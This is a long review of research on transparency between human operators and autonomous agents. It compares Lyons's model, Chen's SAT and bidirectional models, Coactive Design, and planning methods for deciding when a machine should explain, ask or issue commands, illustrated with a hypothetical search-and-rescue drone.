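Corrections to forecasts need more care than corrections to goals. The operator has the authority to decide that timeliness matters more, so the agent is wrong if it disagrees. But that authority doesn't make the operator's forecasts accurate. If the agent estimates a 60% chance that the drone will arrive in time, an operator who changes the figure to 90% out of optimism makes the display worse. A better interface would let the operator correct the inputs to the estimate, such as the wind speed, and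 have the agent recalculate.

Chen's group write that two-way communication would allow person and agent to correct each other's errors, but the loop they prioritize is unequal. The person can directly change the agent's reasoning, while the agent can only give the person information that may change the person's mind.

### What comes from Lyons and what is new

The SAT model's overlap with Lyons dates from 2014, when Chen and colleagues listed Lyons and Havig's paper among its foundations. The original model covered only what an agent communicates about itself. The 2018 revision takes from Lyons the idea of teamwork transparency, in which the agent reports on the division of labour. It also extends the model to the agent's understanding of its teammate's responsibilities and of how the two work together.

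Bidirectional models make less use of Lyons's human state model. The revised model is mainly about roles, goals and reasoning, and has no separate place for a report such as "You seem tired". A drone built to this model would tell its operator who confirms a casualty, but might not report whether the operator is alert enough to do so.

Bidirectional models mainly add a duty for the person to be transparent too. In the 2018 paper, both humans and agents are responsible for keeping their own tasks, and their contributions to shared tasks, transparent. The person shares goals, reasoning and projections, just as the agent does. Chen's group argue that an agent cannot make the best plan unless it understands the person's intent, constraints and overall objective. For example, a drone might search the largest buildings first because it hasn't been told that the operator is looking for a missing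 school bus.

The person must put this information in terms the agent can use, so their reasoning is transparent only as far as the agent's software can represent it. Chen's group describe people communicating their reasoning "within the framework of the agent's decision-making process". If the drone's software represents only distance, fuel and time, an operator who wants it to avoid a funeral must translate the request into something like a no-fly zone. The drone would avoid that area, but nothing in its software would make it avoid the mourners if they moved.

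### Would two-way exchange reduce overload?

Chen's group suggest that bidirectional communication could reduce a person's work, although having to send information as well as read it seems likely to add to it. In one of their experiments, people were less complacent about an agent's advice when it gave its reasons, but further detail undid most of the benefit. The group "posit" that if people could specify their needs directly to the agent, they could have the benefits of transparency without too much information.

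This was a conjecture, as none of the three research programmes in the paper had tested an interface through which the person explained their own reasoning to the agent. The paper lists such interfaces as future work. The mechanism is plausible in some cases. An operator who took a few seconds to tell a drone "Report only casualties until I land the other one" would avoid many alerts. But the operator must first know which reports they can safely miss, and a request that was sensible ten minutes ago may now hide a warning about fuel.

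The experiment may also have tested unclear information more than excess information. The extra detail was the age of the agent's information, in messages such as "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour". Chen's group acknowledge that people could find this ambiguous. An operator might wonder whether the report was an hour old or the fog was an hour away. Letting the operator ask would help, but the question and answer would add to the communication.

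In *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018), a press release from the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen is more cautious. She expects a person's transparency to support the agent's planning, but calls two-way transparency "quite challenging to implement in real time". The release describes the design problem as supporting the exchange without overwhelming the person with information and burden. Two-way exchange might therefore add to the overload it could also relieve.

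Chen's group suggest that a reciprocal relationship could also reduce human bias. They cite Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), who studied people using flight-planning software that made a poor recommendation. Of those who saw the recommendation before exploring the problem themselves, 36% chose it. This finding more directly supports the simpler remedy of having people look at the problem before they see the machine's answer. A two-way interface could help if it asked for the operator's priorities first, but one that invited corrections only after recommending a plan might leave the bias in place.

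### Three meanings of "bidirectional"

Researchers use "bidirectional" for at least three arrangements, which can occur separately.

| Meaning | Example | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's state is visible to the other | A drone shows its current step and what it has detected the operator doing | The operator may have no way to reply |
| Each side sends messages | The operator types "The bridge is closed", and the drone acknowledges it | The drone may not use the message |
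| The machine changes its behaviour on what it learns | The drone plans a route that avoids the bridge | The operator may not know why the route changed |

All three appear in the 2018 paper. It describes the robotic mule's display of what the squad appears to be doing as an "initial step" towards bidirectional transparency. The mule gets this information by observing the soldiers, so they don't need to send it anything. For a system that plans missions for several unmanned vehicles, the paper proposes a chat box that would let the operator write to the agent. It also discusses agents that use human behaviour and reasoning to inform their model of the world.

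It is useful for a soldier to see that the mule has misread the squad, but the soldier also needs a way to correct the error. Chen's group planned to add controls for this, such as one for changing the priority of the mule's constraints. A chat box does not guarantee correction, because software can store a message without changing its plan.

Behaviour can also change without any deliberate message. When the drone sends fewer alerts because it estimates that the operator is busy, and doesn't say so, the operator has no chance to correct that estimate. Full bidirectional transparency requires that the operator can see the drone's understanding and send a correction, that the correction affects what the drone does, and that the drone shows the result.

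Even then, the effect may be temporary. A drone that uses the operator's information to avoid a closed bridge today might plan a route over the same bridge tomorrow. An agent that learns would remember the correction, but it could keep avoiding the bridge after it reopens, so the operator also needs to know what the agent has retained.

The differences matter for experiments. If a team with a chat box and an adaptive planner outperformed a team with neither, the result would not show which feature had helped.

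### The human as senior partner

Barnes and colleagues call two-way exchange "mutual transparency". Person and agent share decisions, but the human remains the "senior partner" with ultimate authority. The arrangement is meant to keep a human responsible in dangerous situations while letting tasks move between person and agent as conditions change.

Barnes and colleagues also warn that a human team is only a metaphor for a person working with an agent. People reason with heuristics, emotion and imagery as well as formal logic. An agent might use if-then rules, probabilities or optimisation, and its results depend on how well that method fits the world. Agents also lack a theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to others, which human teammates use to anticipate what a colleague needs.

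As a result, a person may have to tell a robot things that another person would infer. Barnes and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put a glass of water down. A human helper would look for a table, but a robot that took the words literally might drop the glass or put it on the floor. They judged speech systems such as Siri and Alexa too limited for collaboration in complex settings. Large language models have since made it easier for software to handle free-form instructions, but an agent may understand every word of an instruction and still lack the facts that explain its purpose.

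An operator can supply that purpose by stating the goal instead of the method. In military usage, a "commander's intent" is the overall objective, and those who carry it out may abandon the original plan if they find a better one. An agent told only to send a ground robot to the bridge can do little if the robot breaks down. If the operator had written "Find out by noon whether ambulances can cross", the agent could propose sending a drone.

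Barnes and colleagues describe a planning system in which the operator chooses a general type of mission and sets priorities, such as speed or the choice of sensors. The agent then draws up several plans and displays how well each meets those priorities. This lets the operator check both the plans and the agent's interpretation of the request. If every plan is fast but dangerous, the operator may have given too much weight to speed.

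People can keep ultimate authority without making every decision. In the same report, agents may take the initiative when the operator's workload is high and return it afterwards. A defence system might shoot down an incoming missile by itself when there is no time left for a human to decide. In such cases, people exercise their authority by setting the rules in advance.

Speed therefore limits how far a designer can meet the 2018 demand that people be able to intervene at any time. For driverless cars, Barnes and colleagues argue that a display suggesting immediate action could make the driver intervene wrongly or too slowly. They would automate the emergency response and have the display warn of traffic and pedestrians further ahead, so the driver could still influence the car's plan while there was time to think.

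### Transparency across a system's life

People who don't have time to make a correction during a mission may be able to make it before or afterwards. Holder and colleagues (2021) follow two-way transparency through six stages: conceptual design, detailed design, marketing, training, use and updating. They define it as the ability of both human and AI agents to get the information they need about the team, understand what it means, and project its implications. This definition applies Endsley's three levels to both partners.

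Lyons's 2013 model and the Dynamic SAT model differ, but they do not come from opposing schools. Lyons is one of the paper's five authors, and Eric Holder had worked with Chen on the 2019 report. The paper's definition also draws on a 2020 editorial that Chen and Lyons wrote with Frank Flemisch and Mark Neerincx.

Holder and colleagues recommend using the conceptual design stage to list what each team member needs to know. Holder and Wang (2021) did this for software that acts as a junior cyber analyst. They adapted the SAT levels to map the information the software would need as well as what it would produce, then examined how a person would have to interact with it. The original SAT model starts from the agent's output, so a designer who uses only that model might not ask where the agent's input comes from.

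During detailed design, the team might give users a control for tuning the machine. Holder and colleagues describe a computer vision project that considered letting users choose between precision and sensitivity. On a search drone, a more sensitive setting would find more casualties but also flag more sun-warmed rocks by mistake. An operator with a large ground crew might accept more false alarms than one with a single crew. To choose well, the operator needs the trade-off explained in ordinary terms.

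Marketing and training can give people a false mental model of a machine before the first mission, because staged demonstrations and training sessions with perfected data show it at its best. Holder and colleagues recommend training people with real data from the place where they will use the system, and letting them experience its failures there.

When an operator and a machine disagree during use, recording the operator's reason could help in later cases. For example, the operator might reject a search area suggested by a drone because a local farmer has already checked it. If the drone records only "suggestion rejected", it or its developers may treat the suggestion as a bad one. Holder and colleagues want more research on how people can justify their actions in a form that a machine can interpret, either directly or through its developers.

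An update can change how a machine behaves after people have learned to predict it. Holder and colleagues ask whether users can run the old and new versions together, go back to the old one, or accept only some of the changes. Without such information, they write, users often take it on "blind faith" that an update is an improvement. An operator who has learned to discount the drone's reports from the mountains needs to know whether new software has made its sensors more accurate there. Otherwise, the operator will keep sending search parties to valleys that the drone has reliably cleared.

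Their paper offers practitioners' advice and reports no experiment of its own. Some of the advice rests on unpublished drafts and the authors' experience, so the paper is better evidence of the problems development teams meet than of which remedies work. Holder and colleagues also note that far fewer studies have examined how information flows from users to the machine than from the machine to users.

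## How does each model divide the work between person and machine?

A drone can infer what its operator needs from the operator's behaviour, or the operator can tell it. Lyons's model relies mainly on inference, while bidirectional models also rely on reports from the operator. The difference matters most when the operator has little attention to spare.

### One rescue under three arrangements

In a hypothetical search, an operator supervises two drones looking for missing walkers in a river valley. Each drone flags possible casualties in its images for the operator to check, and asks for approval before it moves to a new area. The operator is also directing an ambulance by radio, and has missed the last three alerts from the drone on the west bank. Heavy rain then reaches that drone and weakens its heat camera. The operator has heard over the radio that the walkers left their car on the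 west bank, but the drone has no access to the radio.

With only robot-to-human transparency, the drone sends three messages: "Heavy rain. My heat camera is working at half its usual range," "I recommend moving to the east bank, where it is dry," and "I could finish the east bank in 20 minutes. The west bank is one-third searched." An operator who reads them can tell that the drone is about to leave the bank where the walkers probably are and refuse permission. But the drone still has no information about the car, so it may recommend the east bank again a few minutes later. It will also keep sending alerts at the same rate, however busy the operator is.

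Lyons's full model adds two messages about the operator and the division of labour: "You have missed three alerts, so you may be overloaded," and "You approve each move at present. I recommend choosing the search areas myself until you have more time." The operator is overloaded, but the drone has offered to take over the wrong task. The news about the car makes the operator the better judge of where to search, while the drone could check more of the images by itself. Lyons suggests letting people switch a robot between levels of automation, so the operator could turn the offer down, but would then be as busy as before, and the drone would have no information about why the offer was unsuitable.

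With bidirectional transparency, the operator can reply, "Stay on the west bank, because they left their car there. Check the images yourself and call me only about clear sightings." The drone revises its plan and answers, "I will search the west bank from lower down, which will take about 50 minutes. In this rain, I may miss people if I report only clear sightings." The operator can check how the drone interpreted the instruction and see the drawbacks of following it. They might then send a ground crew to the west bank, or ask to see the doubtful images after all.

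The operator must read three messages in the one-way model, five in Lyons's model and six in the bidirectional model, where they must also compose a reply.

| Part of the work | Robot-to-human only | Lyons's full model | Bidirectional transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing the rain | Drone | Drone | Drone |
| Working out the operator's state and priorities | Nobody does this for the drone | Drone infers them | Drone infers some, and the operator reports others |
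| Putting information into words | Drone | Drone | Drone and operator |
| Reading or interpreting it | Operator | Operator, who has more to read | Operator and drone |
| Noticing a mistake about the search | Operator | Operator | Operator, or the drone if it can check the operator's statements |
| Noticing a mistake about the operator | Nobody, since the drone displays no estimate | Operator | Operator |
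| Repairing a mistake | Operator refuses or overrides the action | Operator refuses the action or changes the level of automation | Operator corrects the information, and the drone revises its plan |

### Inference by the machine or reporting by the person

In Lyons's model, the machine has a lot to infer. Lyons quotes Inagaki's view that a car safety system needs to understand the situation, the driver's psychological or physiological state and intent, and whether the driver's actions suit the situation. Lyons adds that systems that monitor people and intervene also need to understand their users' goals.

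Some of this is much easier to infer than the rest. An overloaded operator may miss alerts, for example, and a drone can count those. But nothing in the operator's behaviour would reveal where the walkers left their car, so the operator has to tell the drone.

Even a fairly good overload detector would often be wrong. Suppose the operator is overloaded in 10 of every 100 five-minute periods. If the drone detects 9 of those 10, and mistakenly reports overload in 9 of the other 90, then half of its 18 overload messages are false. The operator has to read all 18 to find out which to act on.

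If the operator reports their own workload, the drone doesn't have to guess it, but the operator must remember to report it, perhaps when they are busiest. Reporting works better in advance. The operator knew beforehand that the radio call would take up their attention, and could have told the drone, "I will be on the radio for ten minutes. Check the images yourself." The drone would then not have needed to send its two messages about overload, which it could detect only after the operator had missed some alerts. Detection is still a useful backup, because people can't always foresee when they'll be busy and may not realise how much they are missing.

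The form of the report also affects who does the work. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* notes that a chat box would require either extensive training for the person or an agent that is good at reading natural language, and suggests that the person could also give input by clicking buttons. Clicking a button marked "Stay here" would take the operator less time than writing a sentence, but the drone would not learn about the car and so would have no reason to search near it first.

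### Which mistakes can each arrangement catch?

In all three arrangements, the operator can catch the drone's mistakes about its surroundings. If rain on the lens makes the drone mistake a warm rock for a person, the operator may recognise the rock in the image, but only if they look. Barnes and colleagues note that people rely more on proficient automation even when it is wrong, so if a drone has identified 50 casualties correctly, the operator may not look closely at the 51st.

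If the drone acts on an estimate of the operator's state without displaying it, the operator may not notice a mistake. Suppose the operator has stopped answering because the radio call needs silence. The drone might estimate that they have left their desk and send its alerts to a colleague who has never seen the map. Under Lyons's model, the drone would report, "You appear to be away from your desk," which would expose the error. But if the operator can't reply, the same false message may keep appearing, and they may eventually ignore all such messages, even correct ones. With a return channel, the operator can tell the drone they are present, and it can stop diverting the alerts.

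Lyons's model allows communication from the person to the robot, since the robot might ask a frustrated person whether they need help. But Lyons does not describe what the robot should do with the answer.

The operator can be wrong too. Perhaps they misheard the radio, and the walkers left their car on the east bank. A drone that receives the operator's reason can compare it with its own images and reply, "The only car I have photographed is on the east bank." If the operator had only refused permission to move, the drone would have had nothing to check. But the return channel also lets the operator's mistakes into the drone's plan. If the drone accepted the statement without checking it, it would search the wrong bank more thoroughly than before.

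No arrangement reliably catches a mistake that both sides share. If the operator and the drone both use an old map that omits a footbridge, their plans may agree even though neither plan considers that the walkers could have crossed the river. Exchanging information exposes differences between the two, so they would need another source, such as a recent photograph or a call from a local farmer, to discover the bridge.

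### Should a model treat the person and the machine alike?

Bidirectional models call for transparency from both partners. Lyons and Havig, like Chen's group, support this by arguing that each needs to know the other's intent. In the rescue, the operator can't judge the drone's recommendation without knowing the reason for it, and the drone can't improve the recommendation without the news about the car. That is a good reason for information to go both ways, but it doesn't follow that both sides should supply it in the same way or amount.

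Critics of symmetrical models object that drawing a person and a robot as two similar boxes joined by a double-headed arrow implies that they function alike, when they differ in their bodies, abilities and ways of processing information. A person's perception, interpretation and action constantly influence one another, whereas many robots pass sensor data through a fixed series of steps. An operator who hears about the car may immediately look again at a blurred shape beside it. The drone will do so only if its programmers have linked that kind of news to its image-analysis software.

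People generally form their own goals, while a robot's main goals come from its users and manufacturer. If the drone recommends leaving the rain, the operator may wonder whether this will help the search or only protect the equipment. A full explanation might have to include a decision the manufacturer made years earlier, but a diagram with only one person and one robot leaves the manufacturer out.

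Humanlike communication can hide these differences. Suppose someone teaches a robot the word "cup" by pointing at a cup and naming it, and the robot turns its head to look. The movement shows that the robot has registered the pointing, but not that it has stored the word. The teacher could assume much more if a human pupil did the same. For the same reason, "Understood" would be a poor reply from the drone in the rescue. A better reply would state its revised plan, which the operator can check without assuming that the drone understands as a person would.

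Barnes and colleagues treat the human team only as a metaphor, but they still conclude that human-agent teams need to communicate in a similar way to human teams. A human colleague who saw that the operator was on the radio might deal with the images without being asked. An agent may not, so the operator has reason to tell it more than they would tell a person. But the critics are right that this extra work falls on the operator, and a symmetrical diagram doesn't show how much there is.

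*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a more useful reply. It applies the same design questions to both partners but accepts that their capabilities may differ. A designer would ask what the drone needs from the operator as well as what the operator needs from the drone, without expecting the answers to match. This approach keeps what is sound in the case for symmetry and designs for the differences that critics point out.

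### Deriving the messages from the task

Lyons and Chen's group begin with kinds of information that a machine should convey, whereas Johnson and colleagues begin with the job and ask where one partner's work depends on the other's. A dependency is "hard" if the job can't proceed without help, and "soft" if help would make the work faster or more reliable. A remark such as "It has started to rain" can meet a soft dependency, because the listener could carry on without it but may do better with it.

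Supporting a dependency requires some combination of three properties:

- Observability means that a partner's relevant status, and its knowledge of the team, task and environment, are open to the other.
- Predictability means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around.
- Directability here works both ways, so that each partner can influence the other's behaviour by a command, a suggestion or a timely warning.

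The earlier paper *How to make automated systems team players* called for machines to be observable and directable. It included the machine's next actions in what people should be able to observe. Johnson and colleagues make predictability a separate requirement and apply all three requirements to both the person and the machine.

To find out what a job requires, the designer breaks it into small tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities each one needs. For each task, the designer rates how well each partner could do it alone, from fully capable to not capable at all. The designer then rates whether the other partner could help, and whether that help would be essential, improve reliability or only save time. These ratings show which forms of cooperation are possible, and the designer chooses which of them to support before working out the messages.

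Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot can steer around obstacles but is not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through one, such as a clump of grass. For a person to help with that judgement, they must be able to see the obstacle (observability), their answer must change what the robot does (directability), and the robot must dependably ask before it proceeds (predictability). Fong's robot met all three needs by sending a picture to a handheld computer with a yes-or-no question. If the person took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself.

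The same method gives a short list of exchanges for the drone in the rain:

| Task | Drone alone | Can the operator help? | What the two need to exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying level in the wind | Reliable | No, because the radio link is too slow | Nothing |
| Telling people from warm rocks | Unreliable in rain | Yes, by looking at doubtful images | The image, the operator's answer, and what the drone will do if no answer comes |
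| Choosing which bank to search | Lacks the news about the car | Yes | The drone's intended route and reason, and the operator's correction |
| Estimating the operator's workload | Can count missed alerts | Yes, especially in advance | The drone's estimate and the operator's correction |

A designer who used Lyons's six models as a checklist might have added a report on how the drone stays level, which would be unnecessary because the operator could do nothing with it. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the chosen forms of cooperation require.

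Meeting one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. If the operator lets the drone check the images, they no longer have to look at every one, but they need to know how sure the drone must be before it reports someone. The designer therefore has to repeat the analysis after each change.

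Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This often failed because the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each movement before it happened. But an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abandon the attempt and have the sequence recorded again, so the final version let the operator change, repeat or skip a movement.

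In the five hose runs of the competition, the robot used about 50 of these recorded sequences, and only half ran without the operator intervening. Eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered from every failure. During development, the operator could see the robot's next movement before the team added a way to change it, which supports the distinction between exposing a mistake and being able to correct it.

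The team came first with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. This doesn't prove that the method caused the win, because the 26 teams also differed in their software and operators. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. Their operator directed only one robot, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work for someone supervising two drones and an ambulance.

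One feature of their display suggests how to make corrections less demanding. The operator showed the robot where the hose was by placing a virtual hose over the real one in the camera picture. When the robot's estimate of its own position became inaccurate, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one. The operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back into place, and did so 34 times during the hose runs. Because the virtual hose both displayed the robot's estimate and let the operator correct it, neither the operator nor the robot had to use words. A drone could similarly draw its search area on the map for the operator to move. The operator could quickly drag the area back to the west bank, but would still have to mention the car if they wanted the drone to start there.

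## How can a machine decide what to say and when to ask?

Lyons and Chen's group list what a machine should share, and Johnson and colleagues' method helps a designer work out which exchanges a job needs. But a drone in flight must still decide whether a message is worth the operator's attention at that moment. Researchers in robotics and automated planning have turned this decision into a calculation that the machine can repeat as the situation changes.

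### When is a question worth the interruption?

A machine that is unsure what a person wants can either guess or ask. A simple rule is to ask when:

*chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of interrupting*

Suppose a drone has finished searching one area and must choose the next. The numbers here are invented. The drone estimates a 20% chance that its guess is not the area the operator wants, and a wrong guess would waste 10 minutes, so guessing wastes 2 minutes on average. If the operator is free, answering a question takes them half a minute, so the drone should ask. If the operator is directing an ambulance by radio, the same question might waste 4 minutes because they could lose track of the call and delay the ambulance, so the drone should guess.

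The drone should ask when its chance of guessing wrong is greater than the time lost to an interruption divided by the time lost to a wrong guess. This threshold is 5% when the operator is free and 40% when they are on the radio, so a busy operator should get fewer questions. But if a guess has a 20% chance of wasting an hour, it loses 12 minutes on average. The drone should then interrupt the radio call, because the interruption would lose less time.

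The rule assumes the operator will answer correctly. If a busy operator answers only half of the drone's questions, a question with an hour at stake saves 6 minutes on average instead of 12. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If the radio call will end in a minute, the drone could hover until then and ask, losing a minute and a half in total, which is better than guessing or interrupting.

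A similar calculation applies when the drone has something to report. The report is worthwhile if the mistakes it is likely to prevent would be worse than losing the time the operator spends reading it. To make this comparison, the drone needs a rough estimate of what the operator already believes.

### Choosing the smallest useful explanation

A plan can look wrong to a person who has different information from the machine. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that the machine should explain such a plan by correcting the differences that matter. By a "model" they mean a formal description of a planning problem. It contains the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, with the requirements, effects and cost of each action. Their method uses the following symbols, slightly simplified here:

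- Mᴿ is the robot's own model.
- Mᴴ is the person's version of that model, which in practice the robot has to estimate.
- π* is the cheapest plan according to Mᴿ.
- C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M.
- C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in model M.

The robot needs to explain its plan, π*, when C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ), which means the person can think of a plan that seems better. The explanation is a set of corrections that changes the person's model, Mᴴ, into a new model, M′. It is complete when C(π*, M′) = C*(M′), because no other plan then looks better to the person.

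For example, suppose a drone can fly to a school by three routes. The times are again invented, and are in minutes.

| Route | Drone's model (Mᴿ) | Operator's model (Mᴴ) | What the operator has not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the ridge | 16 | 8 | There is a strong headwind |
| Along the river | 15 | 13 | The drone must avoid a new power line |
| Along the road | 14 | 12 | The drone must fly around a hospital |

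The drone chooses the road. The operator believes the road takes 12 minutes and the ridge takes 8, so the drone seems to be wasting 4 minutes. It could send all three corrections, but one is enough: "There is a headwind over the ridge, so that route would take 16 minutes." The operator now compares 16, 13 and 12 minutes, and agrees that the road is best. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest explanation that achieves this a "minimally complete explanation".

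Such an explanation can fail when the operator learns something new. If they hear about the hospital, they will expect the road to take 14 minutes and the river only 13, so the drone's choice will look wrong again. A "minimally monotonic explanation" is the shortest one that stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person discovers. Here, the drone would mention both the headwind and the power line. The operator would then expect the river to take 15 minutes, so the road would still look best after they heard about the hospital.

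The paper's example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm before it moves or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this would see the tucking as a wasted step. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software starts with the person's model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Three differences between the person's model and the robot's give 8 possible sets, but ten give 1,024, and the software may have to solve a new planning problem for each. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests on block-stacking problems, the search time for one problem rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten, which is too long for an operator to wait for an explanation during a rescue.

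The amount of reading the method saved also varied. For four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the shortest explanations contained two or three corrections. For four delivery problems with five differences, they contained four or five, so the method saved little or no reading. The researchers tested only the software, using models of the person that they made by randomly deleting parts of the robot's model. The tests don't show whether people find the short explanations clear.

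There may also be several explanations of the same length. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users do not value these equally, even when they are equivalent in theory. The 2017 method also assumes that the person plans as well as the machine. An operator who has never considered the river route doesn't need to hear about the power line, even if the calculation includes it.

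The machine can sometimes avoid explaining by choosing the plan that the person expects. The drone could fly over the ridge, which would take 2 minutes longer than the road. This may be worthwhile if an explanation would take a busy operator 4 minutes, but the operator would still expect the flight to take 8 minutes and might think the drone had broken down when it had not arrived after 10.

Another approach lets the person choose what needs explaining. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a person's question adds a constraint to the planning problem. If the operator asked, "Why not the river?", the drone could find the best plan that uses the river and reply that that plan takes a minute longer. The drone would not have to guess which alternative the operator had in mind, but the operator would need time to ask.

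### Weighing messages against actions

Model reconciliation determines the content of an explanation but not when to give it. In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) present CommPlan, a framework that chooses messages and physical actions together. They tested it in a kitchen where a person and a robot arm prepare four meals. The person makes sandwiches while the robot pours juice into cups placed around the same work area. The two can't safely work at the same spot, so the robot needs to predict where the person will go next.

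The robot can announce its next action, ask "Where are you going?", or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular place. The person can tell the robot where they are going, either in reply to a question or unprompted. CommPlan treats the robot's choice as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a series of decisions in which some of the relevant facts are hidden. The robot can see the person and the cups, but the person's next destination is hidden. The calculation has four steps:

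1. The robot assigns a probability to each place the person might go, based on what it has seen and heard.
2. For each movement or message available to it, the robot predicts how the person might respond and how the task would continue.
3. It scores these futures, with penalties for time, collisions and communication.
4. It takes the option with the best expected score, then repeats the calculation with new observations. Each decision takes 0.3 seconds.

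A question is valuable only if the answer could change what the robot does, as in the ask-or-guess rule. If the robot would fill the same cup wherever the person went, asking where they were going would only interrupt them.

To discourage the robot from sending messages in bursts, Unhelkar and colleagues penalize a message more if it comes soon after another. In the kitchen, the penalty for a message sent *t* seconds after the last one is 15^(1 − *t*/3) points for the first three seconds. It falls from 15 points to about 4 after a second and a half, and reaches its minimum of 1 after three seconds.

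However, the penalty doesn't depend on how busy the person is. Three seconds after its last message, a robot using this formula would apply the same penalty to interrupting an operator on an emergency call as to interrupting one with nothing to do. Unhelkar and colleagues describe the cost of communication as an under-explored problem, and note that in other tasks the hidden facts could include the person's attention and workload. A drone could then estimate the operator's workload from missed alerts, and raise the penalty for interrupting when the workload is high.

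CommPlan also needs a model of how people behave. The researchers recorded three people preparing meals without communication and used the recordings to learn how people move from one place to the next. They set the effects of communication by hand, for example by assuming a 90% chance that a person would answer a question and a 1% chance that a person would volunteer their destination.

They then tested the robot with 15 participants, who each worked with three versions of it. One was silent, one used CommPlan, and one followed rules the researchers had written. Those rules told the robot to announce each new activity, to request a different location if it expected a conflict while the person was collecting ingredients, and to ask where the person was going when every destination had a probability below 35%.

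| Version | Average team score (higher is better) | Average time | Average number of robot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
| Written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than both of the others. The robot with written rules had a lower average score than the silent one, although it averaged only one message fewer than CommPlan. One possible problem with the rules is their fixed 35% threshold, which ignores the consequences of a wrong guess. The robot would ask even when every likely destination was safely out of its way.

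The benefit to the participants is less certain. CommPlan was designed to improve the team score. The differences in completion time (p = 0.11) and in participants' opinions of the robot were not statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from questions, since CommPlan could also use announcements and requests.

### Choosing whether to insist, speak or give way

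A robot may have reason to try to change what a person will do, even after predicting it. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) studies a person and a robot carrying a table through a doorway. The robot's camera can see the exit only if the robot faces the door, but the person may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

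Their planner estimates two hidden quantities. Adaptability is the probability that the person will switch to the robot's strategy after the robot pushes the other way. Compliance is the probability that they will switch after a spoken command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." The robot can also make a statement about itself, which the researchers expected to make people more adaptable. In the main study, this statement was "I think I know the best way of doing the task."

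The robot updates its beliefs after each disagreement. As a simplified example, suppose it starts by giving equal probability to adaptabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the person refuses to switch, their adaptability can't be 1, and 0 becomes twice as likely as 0.5, because a person with an adaptability of 0.5 would have refused only half the time. The robot's estimate of the chance that the person will switch next time falls from 50% to about 17%. After a second refusal it falls to 10%, so pushing again is unlikely to help.

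The robot must then decide whether to speak or give way. In the researchers' simulations, the better strategy was worth 20 points and the other 15, and each step of delay reduced the value by 10%. If the robot gives way at once, it gets 15 points. If it gives a command first, it gets 18 points when the person complies and 13.5 when the person refuses and the robot then gives way. The command is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the person will comply. This calculation assumes that the robot gives only one command and that both strategies take equally long, whereas the full planner can consider longer sequences.

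Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the planner online, where participants clicked buttons to choose turns and watched videos of the results. They recruited 200 people and analysed data from 151, after excluding those who already preferred the robot's strategy, failed an attention check or gave incomplete data. Each participant worked with one version of the robot. When the robot could only push, 60% of participants switched to the better strategy, compared with 79% when it could also say it knew the best way and 100% when it could use commands. Commands were significantly more effective than either alternative, but the difference between 60% and 79% was not statistically significant.

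In comments afterwards, some participants doubted that the robot knew the best way. The researchers ran two follow-up studies, each with 52 new people, and compared them with the participants who had heard the original statement, 79% of whom had switched. When the robot said "I know the best way of doing the task", 90% switched, which was not a significant improvement. When it said "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera", 94% switched, which was a significant improvement. People could connect the camera to the direction the robot faced, but they had no way to check its claim to know best.

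The commands did not appear to damage trust. Participants' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness were statistically equivalent whether it used commands or only pushed. The researchers did not find this equivalence for the original statement and concluded that the statement had failed to retain trust, but the lack of demonstrated equivalence doesn't prove that its ratings were lower.

In all these studies, the robot was right about the table. A command that everybody follows would be dangerous if the robot were wrong. For example, a drone that hasn't received the news about the walkers' car might tell its operator to leave the west bank. Giving a reason would help the operator notice that the drone lacks this information, but a planner that scores messages only by whether people change course would not count this benefit.

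Model reconciliation has a similar problem because it chooses corrections to make the robot's plan look best. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model, and point out that without this restriction a planner could produce explanations that contradict that model. The restriction prevents deliberate deception, but explanations can still be false if the robot's model is wrong.

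### Which directions do the methods cover?

The three methods cover robot-to-human transparency best. Each also estimates something about the person, but none is designed to report that estimate.

| Method | Robot-to-human | Robot-of-human | Human-to-robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | Corrects the person's model of the plan | Uses an estimate of the person's model without reporting it | Mentions negotiation but does not develop it |
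| Unhelkar and colleagues | Announces the robot's next action | Estimates the person's destination without reporting it | Person states their destination |
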